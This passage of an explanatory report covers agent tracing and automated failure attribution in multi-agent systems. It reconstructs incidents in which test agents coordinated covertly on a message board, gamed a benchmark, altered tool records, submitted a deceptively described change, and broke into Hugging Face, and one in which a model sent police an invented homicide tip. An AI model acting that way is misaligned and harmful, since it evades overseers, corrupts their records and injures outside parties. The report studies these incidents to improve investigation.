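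Naik and colleagues compare Traccia with eight other products, but they make Traccia, so the comparison needs checking. They rate LangSmith's tracing as "proprietary", although LangChain documents import and export through OpenTelemetry. They also call Datadog's tracing proprietary, but Datadog's *OTLP trace export* explains how to send OpenTelemetry data from its libraries. Their only evidence for Traccia is the loan example, and they report no measurements of Traccia's speed, completeness or usefulness to an auditor.

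Traccia stores reviews and incident reports in a separate database that its routine clean-up doesn't touch, but raw traces expire after a period set by the customer's billing plan. An auditor could therefore find an approved decision whose trace no longer exists. To keep the evidence behind an approval, a company has to export the trace along with it before the trace expires.

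## What could investigators reconstruct from the records of real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit a given weakness in software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Some of these agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research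 model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) arrived at these figures after six days with the records at OpenAI's offices, and report them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI could redact non-public details from the report, but the three state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

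### Two records with no shared ID

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The rest included about 63,000 separate messages. The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

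No trace ID linked the posts to the transcripts. Agents signed their posts with names they had made up, such as "PHASEONE10841", and Wijk and colleagues weren't sure at first that a name always meant the same agent. To match posts to transcripts, they had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and pick out from each section the five most important posts the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. They then paired the place where each post was written with the places where it was read. This recovers the sends and receipts that Lamport's second rule depends on, but only for the posts the model selected.

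The pairs helped show which agents were directing others. When Wijk and colleagues had only some of the transcripts, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The fuller set showed that it was usually the name of one agent, which had organised hundreds of others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Parent links would not have shown this, because OpenAI's software, not the coordinating agent, had started all the runs.

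Some of the links are weak. Wijk and colleagues write that the first agent to find working Hugging Face credentials "likely" got the job from one particular agent. Their evidence is a line in its reasoning about needing to report back to that agent.

### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to recover them. Wijk and colleagues could follow each agent's steps in order, but without timestamps they couldn't easily line them up with another agent's.

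The real time sometimes appeared during an agent's work, for example when it ran a command that prints the date. Wijk and colleagues used these times as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If 10:00 appeared at one step and 10:10 appeared 20 steps later, the fifth step after the first reading would be timed at 10:02:30.

To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the actual time. In about 139,000 such trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had a close neighbour. Estimates in long stretches without a known time, or near the start or end of a run, could be hours off, and the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of ten actions that fell between fixed points,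 and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

That is good enough for the main sequence of events. Agents found working credentials on the morning of 10 July, began extracting files from Hugging Face early the next day, and were running their own commands on its servers by that afternoon. If two agents made a discovery a minute apart, it can't settle which was first, and a matched post is better evidence of the order.

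### How much activity was missing

OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. Wijk and colleagues asked for a broader set chosen by a simpler rule. OpenAI then searched for ExploitGym transcripts containing the message board's address and found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set.

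To test the larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent that wrote the message but not the action, and for one it found neither. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Finding the action for 93 of 100 sampled messages is compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%.

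Container resets erased some of the missing activity. A container is the isolated environment where an agent's commands run. When one reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and its transcript lost the most recent steps, but anything it had posted stayed on the board. Using a separate method, Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts end too early for unknown reasons.

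The test can't measure activity that left no message on the board. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, although Wijk and colleagues think this was a small minority of the communication. They also can't be certain that the board itself was intact, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete posts, but Wijk and colleagues never saw an attempt succeed.

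Agents had also altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious alterations, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. By contrast, OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received. Wijk and colleagues don't discuss the difference because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. A second record that the agents can't reach, like the one Dai and colleagues tested, would help resolve the difference.

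### Relying on AI analysts

Three people couldn't read this much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked parts of the analysis by hand but often had to trust the agents' summaries.

The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered tool records.

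The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, so an investigator relying on it would have judged the agent too leniently.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Having an unrelated model repeat part of the work would have reduced this risk.

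### What each company's records showed

Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the attackers moved through the company's systems and what they reached. By then the company had also recognised that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model powered the agents.

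Hugging Face used AI for its analysis too. The safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests to process the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the investigators had to work through records cluttered with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software.

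Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of that detail came from some of the agents' logs, which the company recovered while stopping the attack from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. It then matched the actions in those logs to its platform's records and could report that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to the test.

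| Records | What they showed | What they could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs and the agents' logs it recovered | Commands on its servers, credentials taken, customer data accessed | Which model the agents used, and how OpenAI had trained it |
| Message board and transcripts | The agents' stated reasons, and which agents gave work to others | The full damage at Hugging Face |
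| OpenAI's security and training records | Earlier warning signs, and changes in behaviour during training | Which customer data the agents had accessed at Hugging Face |

The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the attack similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. They feared that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, but OpenAI used no such grader.

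Written reasoning is only weak evidence of why a model acts as it does, but the agents' behaviour supports this explanation, since agents that already had the answers would gain little by stealing them. Hugging Face couldn't easily have learned this from its own logs, because a search for solutions and a search for scoring rules would lead to many of the same files.

The two companies connected their investigations a week after the attack had ended, using stolen credentials as the shared ID that a trace would normally provide. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these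 credentials during its response. Hugging Face had also come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system.

### Questions that outsiders could not examine

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for their investigation. These did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company had handled the incident. The main evidence on training and safeguards comes from OpenAI itself.

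OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks contributed to the incident, although agents that can't finish a task also stay active longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

OpenAI also searched its records of past training runs. It found that models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one run that contributed to the research model. Both are plausible causes, but an outsider would need the training records to check them. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

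OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym.

### Which gaps could better tracing have closed?

Ordinary spans would have made the clock reconstruction unnecessary. They could also have explained why a large share of the agents on the board, including some of the main coordinators, stopped at once in the middle of the attack, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they couldn't confirm it. If OpenAI had kept a root span for each run, with an attribute recording why the run ended, the researchers could have looked up the cause.

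A separate Artifactory credential for each run would have helped investigators connect the message board to the transcripts, because they could have looked up who wrote each post instead of having an AI model search for the author. Many of OpenAI's research programs shared a single credential until early July, so investigators couldn't use it to identify which agent made a request. OpenAI then withdrew that credential from new runs, but agents could still browse Artifactory without logging in. Saving each step to separate, append-only storage would also have preserved the activity that the resets erased.

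Context propagation would have helped less. A `traceparent` header travels only if the software sends it, and these agents reached Hugging Face by routes OpenAI never meant them to use. An agent evading its restrictions also has no reason to pass on an ID that can be traced to it.

More records would not have fixed OpenAI's slow response either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, staff investigated an alert and linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

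The agents often stated in their reasoning what they were doing, but OpenAI's monitoring of such reasoning had focused on its internal coding agents. The company has since extended the monitoring to training and testing, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### A false police tip

Anthropic took much longer to report a smaller incident. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to come up with example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in a report on several unintended actions its models had taken on real websites.

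Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote in the tip that it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Every step succeeded, so an investigator would need the text of both the page and the tip to see that the model had made the story up.

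The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic most likely made the discovery from its own saved transcripts, since it told the police rather than hearing from them. It had found earlier incidents this way. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, which Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic found that models had compromised the systems of three organisations.

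That review missed a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider search found a fourth case, from January. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In these tests, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An investigator with only the transcript might therefore mistake a real attack for a simulated one, but a network log would show where the traffic went.

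The results of a transcript search also depend on what investigators search for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that looked for agents escaping their test environments or exploiting mistakes in the setup. An agent's use of a police form on a public web page fits neither description well, because the task called for using web pages.

Anthropic could probably have found the tip sooner if it had recorded every submission to an outside website as its own span, with the address and the submitted text. Software could then have listed these spans for someone to review the same day. Transcripts also have to last long enough to be searched later. Under LangSmith's basic retention period, this transcript would have expired at the start of August.

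Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

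## How well can software pick out the failing agent and step?

Wijk and colleagues could check only part of what their AI analysts reported. To measure how often such diagnoses are right, researchers need failures whose cause is already known. In tests of automated failure attribution, they give a program the log of a failed run, ask it to name the responsible agent and step, and compare its answer with a human label. In tests from October 2026, the best models named the labelled step in about half of short runs and in 25% to 39% of longer ones.

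### The earliest mistake that mattered

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and released Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. A run can contain several mistakes, some of them harmless because a later agent corrects them. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a "decisive error". Suppose someone replaces the action at step *t* with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps alone and lets the later steps follow from the change. If the run then succeeds, the error at step *t* was decisive. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest one is the answer. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one:

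```
step t is decisive if  Z(run) = 1  and  Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
answer = the smallest such t, and the agent that acted at t
```

In the revenue example, the failing step under this rule is the coordinator's vague request, if asking for "revenue for 2025" would have led to the right figure. Under TraceElephant's rule, it is the checker's approval, so a program that blames the coordinator would be wrong.

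Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Captain-Agent built 126 of these systems, which produced one failure each, and Magentic-One produced the other 58 failures. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of research and web tasks. Captain-Agent's runs have 5 to 10 steps and average 8.7. Magentic-One's have 5 to 130 steps, with an average of 51.6 and a median of 32. Below, "short runs" are Captain-Agent's and "long runs" are Magentic-One's.

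Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each failure they recorded the agent, the step, the reason and whether they were certain. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, partly because the experts sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the missing information was there. The definition depends on what a corrected run would have done, but they judged this without re-running the systems.

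### Three ways to ask a model

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error:

- **Whole log at once.** The model reads the complete log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

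The table gives their 2025 results for GPT-4o when it did not know the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess, as published | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

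Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the failing agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents before choosing. The step-by-step method has to choose before reading the rest of the log, so it may stop at a mistake that a later agent corrects. It was better at finding the failing step in long runs, where a model reading everything at once has to pick one line out of a very long text.

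On short runs, GPT-4o found the failing step slightly more often than a uniform random guess would, which is still a poor result. Every method scored below the published random score, but that score looks too high. If runs have between 5 and 10 steps and average 8.7, picking a step uniformly at random can't be right more than about 13% of the time, so the published score must come from some other guessing rule.

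Giving GPT-4o the question's correct answer raised its step-by-step accuracy on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%, but two of the other step scores fell slightly.

A guess that is a few steps off can also help someone who plans to read the log anyway. On long runs, the whole-log method named the exact step in about 4% of cases and came within five steps of it in 43%. The 43% is less impressive than it seems, because an eleven-step window covers a third of a median-length run.

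The methods were more dependable in aggregate than on individual failures. Across the long runs, all three methods and the experts blamed the web-browsing agent most often. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

### Scores of more recent models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on part of Who&When:

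| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

These models do far better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues report that the short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so a random guess would find the failing step about 11% of the time in short runs and 3% in long ones. Relative to chance, the models did better on the long runs, even though their accuracy there was lower.

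The differences between the models are much less certain. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many runs they used, but every percentage fits 63 short runs and 28 long ones. One long run therefore changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. Opus 4.8 found the failing step in 11 long runs and Opus 5 in 10. The 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 54% for a score of 10 out of 28, and about 13% to 43% for GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 out of 28.

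The 2025 scores for GPT-4o come from all 184 failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer test's scores. Its long runs were probably easier on average, since the full set averages 51.6 steps. The small open-weight models that Zheng and colleagues tested on the same runs are a fairer baseline. With the same kind of prompt, the best of these models found the failing step in 22% of short runs and 11% of long ones.

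Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models do not consistently do better, which is true among the seven small models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters each. On long runs, the commercial models scored more than twice as high as the best small model, a bigger lead than the modest one Zheng and colleagues describe. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not tested and may do better still.

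Some of the models' remaining errors may be due to Who&When itself, which leaves out the agents' inputs and counts a model as wrong if it names a different but defensible step.

### Training a model on known failures

Diagnosing thousands of failures with a large model can be expensive. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained for the job. The researchers needed far more labelled failures than people could produce by hand, so they generated the labels automatically.

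For each failed run, a model given the correct answer proposed a small fix at every step, and the system continued from there. The researchers labelled the first step whose fix led to success as the cause of the failure. They also corrupted one step in each of a set of successful runs and, if the run then failed, labelled that step as the cause. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent frameworks.

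They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, by rewarding good guesses. Half the reward depended on naming the right agent and half on how close the guess was to the right step:

```
step reward = exp( -d² / 2 ),  where d = distance from the right step
```

An exact answer scored 1, a guess one step away scored 0.61, and a guess two steps away scored 0.14. This partial credit lets the model learn from answers that are nearly right.

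Without being given the correct answer, Qwen3-8B found the failing step in 5.6% of short runs and 3.5% of long ones before training. The trained version, AgenTracer-8B, found it in 37.3% and 20.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, scored 38.8% and 19.0% on the same runs with the same whole-log method.

The tracer and Claude Sonnet 4 are roughly tied on these step scores, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that their tracer consistently beats such models. Claude was slightly ahead on short runs, and the tracer led by only one run out of 58 on long runs. The tracer was clearly better at naming the agent, scoring about 64% on both short and long runs, compared with about 50% for Claude. Its diagnoses also seem useful in practice, since three agent systems improved their results by 4.8% to 14.2% when they retried their failed tasks with its feedback.

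### Comparing many runs of the same task

The methods above analyze a single log. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, instead rerun the failed task 20 times and look for actions that occur more often in failures than in successes. Their method, FAMAS, adapts a software-testing technique which treats lines of code that run mostly in failing tests as likely locations of the bug.

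Suppose a developer runs the revenue task five more times. The models don't always reply in the same way, so three of the six runs fail and three succeed:

| Run | Result | Coordinator's request omits the year | Researcher labels the 2024 figure 2025 | Analyst calculates growth | Checker approves without a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | Failed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Failed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
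| 3 | Failed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Passed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Passed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Passed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

FAMAS starts from a formula called Kulczynski2, which averages two shares. One is the share of failed runs that contain the action, and the other is the share of runs containing the action that failed:

```
score = 1/2 × ( failed runs with the action / all failed runs
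              + failed runs with the action / all runs with the action )
```

| Action | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's wrong label | 1/2 × (3/3 + 3/4) | 0.88 |
| Checker's approval | 1/2 × (3/3 + 3/5) | 0.80 |
| Analyst's calculation | 1/2 × (3/3 + 3/6) | 0.75 |
| Coordinator's vague request | 1/2 × (2/3 + 2/4) | 0.58 |

The researcher's wrong label ranks first. The analyst's calculation is harmless but scores fairly high because it occurs in every run. The vague request ranks last, and in these invented runs the failure rate was 50% with or without it. Someone reading only the original log could easily have blamed the coordinator. However, six runs are too few to be conclusive.

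FAMAS then adjusts the score in several ways. One adjustment, which can outweigh everything else, multiplies the score of any action that occurs repeatedly in the original failed run. With Ge and colleagues' settings, an action that occurs twice has its score multiplied by about 7.6. If the coordinator had sent its vague request twice in run 1, the request would have moved from last place to first, whatever the other adjustments were.

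On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of failures and the right action in 29.4%. Unusually, it did better on long runs (41.4% of actions) than on short ones (23.8%), probably because its formula includes a bonus for repetition and agents in long runs often retry the same thing. The unadjusted formula scored only 24.1% on long runs.

These figures measure accuracy in identifying the failing action, not the exact step. FAMAS uses a language model to group equivalent steps into actions, so a web search at step 3 and a similar search at step 21 count as the same one. It also needs the correct answer to the question to determine which of the new runs succeeded. Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, almost all of it spent rerunning the task and processing the logs.

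### Dependency graphs and imagined corrections

A log lists steps in order, but the model reading it has to infer which steps affected which. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that accuracy depends on both the model and how software presents the trace. Several methods therefore turn the log into a graph before looking for the error.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model list every suspicious step and then draw links between steps. The model links one step to a later one only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. It then uses the resulting graph to choose a likely culprit.

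DCFA then checks the neighbouring steps in the graph. It writes a corrected version of the run and uses a model to predict what the final answer would be if only the first step were corrected, then the first two, and so on, so no agent has to run again. DCFA treats the step at which the predicted answer moves closest to the correct one as the most likely cause of the failure.

In one failure, a web agent returned incomplete definitions of a programming language's symbols at step 8, the coordinator passed them on at step 9, and another agent made up a solution at step 12. DCFA chose step 12, which matches the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that correcting either earlier step would have reduced the damage but not fully prevented the failure.

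DCFA's procedure doesn't quite follow Who&When's definition, because it corrects the early steps but leaves the later ones unchanged. In the revenue example, it would pair a corrected request for 2025 revenue with the researcher's original wrong reply. The predicted answer might not improve until the reply was corrected too, so DCFA could blame the researcher when the definition blames the coordinator.

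Another method, "Abduct, Act, Predict" (West et al., 2025), reasons in a single prompt without building a graph. The model is prompted to infer a hidden cause of the failure, propose a specific correction, and predict whether the next few steps would then have gone well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran both methods and four others with the same six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all of Who&When. These are the average step accuracies:

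| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Approximate time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 20.8% | 3.7% | 15 s |
| Abduct, Act, Predict | 21.0% | 8.3% | 15 s |
| Binary search | 25.1% | 8.3% | 25 s |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% | 61 s |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% | 31 s |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% | 300 s |

ECHO summarises the log at several levels of detail and combines several analyses of it. Asking the model to imagine a correction hardly helped on short runs and helped somewhat on long ones. Reading the log step by step was more accurate on both. DCFA did best, but it uses the correct answer to the question, which may explain part of its lead if the other methods ran without it.

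Comparing scores across papers is much less reliable than comparing them within one table. For example, *AgenTracer* reports that DeepSeek-R1 finds the failing step in about 30% of short runs from Who&When when it reads the whole log, while *DCFA* reports 17%. The model, method and data are nominally the same, so details such as the wording of the prompt probably explain the difference.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a graph method that works without the correct answer. EMFA starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards to find the source of the bad information. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. A model then considers up to four candidates and judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

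With GPT-4o, EMFA found the failing step in 50.0% of short runs and 32.8% of long ones. A simpler version, in which GPT-4o chose the suspects directly from the log, scored 29.4% and 19.0%. Both tests used the same model and data, and neither provided the correct answer, so this is good evidence that tracing the errors helped. It also suggests that a better procedure can make up for much of the disadvantage of using an older model.

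But EMFA did worse with newer open-weight models, scoring 39.7% on short runs with Qwen3.5-397B and 40.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liao and colleagues may have tuned their prompts to GPT-4o. EMFA also contains fixed rules for deciding whether to blame, for example, the agent that wrote a bad plan or the agent that carried it out. If those rules match the habits of Who&When's labellers, EMFA could score lower on failures that other people labelled.

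### Looking inside the model

Prompting measures only what a model writes. Zheng and colleagues also examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They recorded the activations of seven small open-weight models at the end of each step in a log. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the labelled step from the others. For a new run, the probe gives each step a score and picks the highest:

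```
score(step) = w · x + b,  where x = the step's activations, after scaling
```

The training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The model itself doesn't change.

For every model, the probe found the failing step more often than any of three prompting methods. With Qwen 7B, it was right in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones, while the best prompting results were 14.3% and 7.1%. The probe on this small model performed close to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 50.8% and 25.0% on the same runs with prompting alone.

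Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", meaning that the models contain the right answer but fail to write it. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the probe was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, while the prompted models were given no examples. The probe may have learned where in a run the labelled step tends to be, or which kinds of agent the labellers often blame. Position alone can be very informative, as it was in Wang's synthetic AgentTrace failures. A fair test would compare the probe with a classifier that uses only each step's position and the agent's name.

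A second experiment provides some evidence that the model's internal processing contains a useful signal. Zheng and colleagues looked for attention heads, small components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, whose attention tended to fall on the labelled step. They picked a step by a vote among up to five of these heads, then adjusted other heads to make the model more likely to write that step's number. This method, which they call "grafting", beat the best prompt for all seven models on both short and long runs, but it relied on labelled examples to choose the heads.

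Both techniques require access to a model's internals, so a developer can use them with an open-weight model but not with a hosted one such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

### Finding planted faults in traces

Who&When covers mistakes by agents, but systems also fail because a tool is down, a message goes to the wrong agent or a safety check doesn't work. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tests whether models can recognise such faults from traces. Its benchmark uses five applications whose agents communicate through A2A and call tools through MCP. The researchers ran five tasks in each application, once normally and once with each of ten planted faults, which gave 275 traces. They removed every direct sign that a fault had been planted, then asked models to name the fault and the component it affected.

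The strongest of the five models tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the cases that had one, and got both right in 22%. Its results varied greatly by fault:

| Planted fault | What happens | Right type among top three guesses (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returns an error | 24 |
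| Agent timeout | A call to another agent exceeds its time limit | 23 |
| Tool delay | A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 |
| Wrong agent | A task goes to an agent that shouldn't receive it | 10 |
| Agent delay | Another agent responds about 15 seconds late | 7 |
| Corrupted output | A tool's result contains altered content | 4 |
| Wrong tool | A call reaches a different tool | 3 |
| Loop | An agent repeats the same call at least three times | 2 |
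| Guardrail bypass | A safety check lets through a request it should block | 1 |
| Oversized response | A very long response fills up the model's context | 0 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro did well when the trace contained an explicit error but usually failed when every span looked normal. It included corrupted output, the closest match to a database that returns the wrong year's revenue, among its top three guesses in only 4 of 25 cases.

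The result for loops is surprising, because the trace format shows how often each identical call occurs. A simple program that counts repeated calls would probably find more loops, but it would need to ignore normal repetition, such as the 1,591 identical calls the framework made in one run to check for new events. The researchers leave such rule-based detectors to future work.

Giving Qwen3-14B a normal run of the same task for comparison raised the rate at which its top three included the right fault by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools. It didn't help with the bypassed safety check, because the check also reported a pass, correctly, in the normal run, so the two records looked the same. To detect the bypass, a model would need the policy and would have to judge the request against it.

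A diagnosis can also change between runs. When DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed the same traces again, its first choice differed in 48% of cases, though its overall accuracy barely changed. Anyone investigating a single important failure should therefore repeat the diagnosis several times before relying on it.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Researchers plant faults to be sure of the label because, as Seyedghorban and colleagues note, the faulty step is then known by construction. But planted faults may make a test easier. In the runtime study, the researchers compared each faulty trace with its normal counterpart and repaired any planted fault that had not left the expected signal, but natural faults are not guaranteed to leave one. A planted fault also usually occurs in a run that was otherwise going well, whereas the Who&When labellers often found mistakes by several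 agents in one run and had to decide which was the most serious.

Wang's AgentTrace found planted bugs in its synthetic failures far more often than any of these methods finds the labelled step in Who&When. But the data and methods also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from planting the bugs. Other generated failures are harder. On the coding runs in *AgenTracer*'s own test set, which includes both planted faults and automatically labelled natural ones, Claude Sonnet 4 found the step in 11.0% of cases, compared with 38.8% on Who&When's short runs. Measuring the effect of planting would require natural and planted failures from the same system, with similar lengths and equally reliable labels.

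## Can re-running a failed task show which step caused the failure?

Who&When's labellers had to judge what a corrected run would have done, but a developer who can replay the run can test such a judgement. To test whether the coordinator's vague request caused the failure in the revenue example, the developer restores the system to its state just before the request, adds the year to the request, lets the agents continue, and compares the new report with the right answer.

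*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the procedure formally but assumes that an "oracle" supplies the ideal action at each step. In practice, a person or another model has to write the correction.

### What a developer has to save

One way to restore a run is to start it again and play back the recorded results of its model and tool calls. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a tool that does this. Whenever an agent calls a model or a tool, SymTrace intercepts the call and compares it with the next one in the record. It returns the recorded result if the two match and stops the replay if they don't. At the chosen step, SymTrace makes the change and lets later calls go to the real models and tools.

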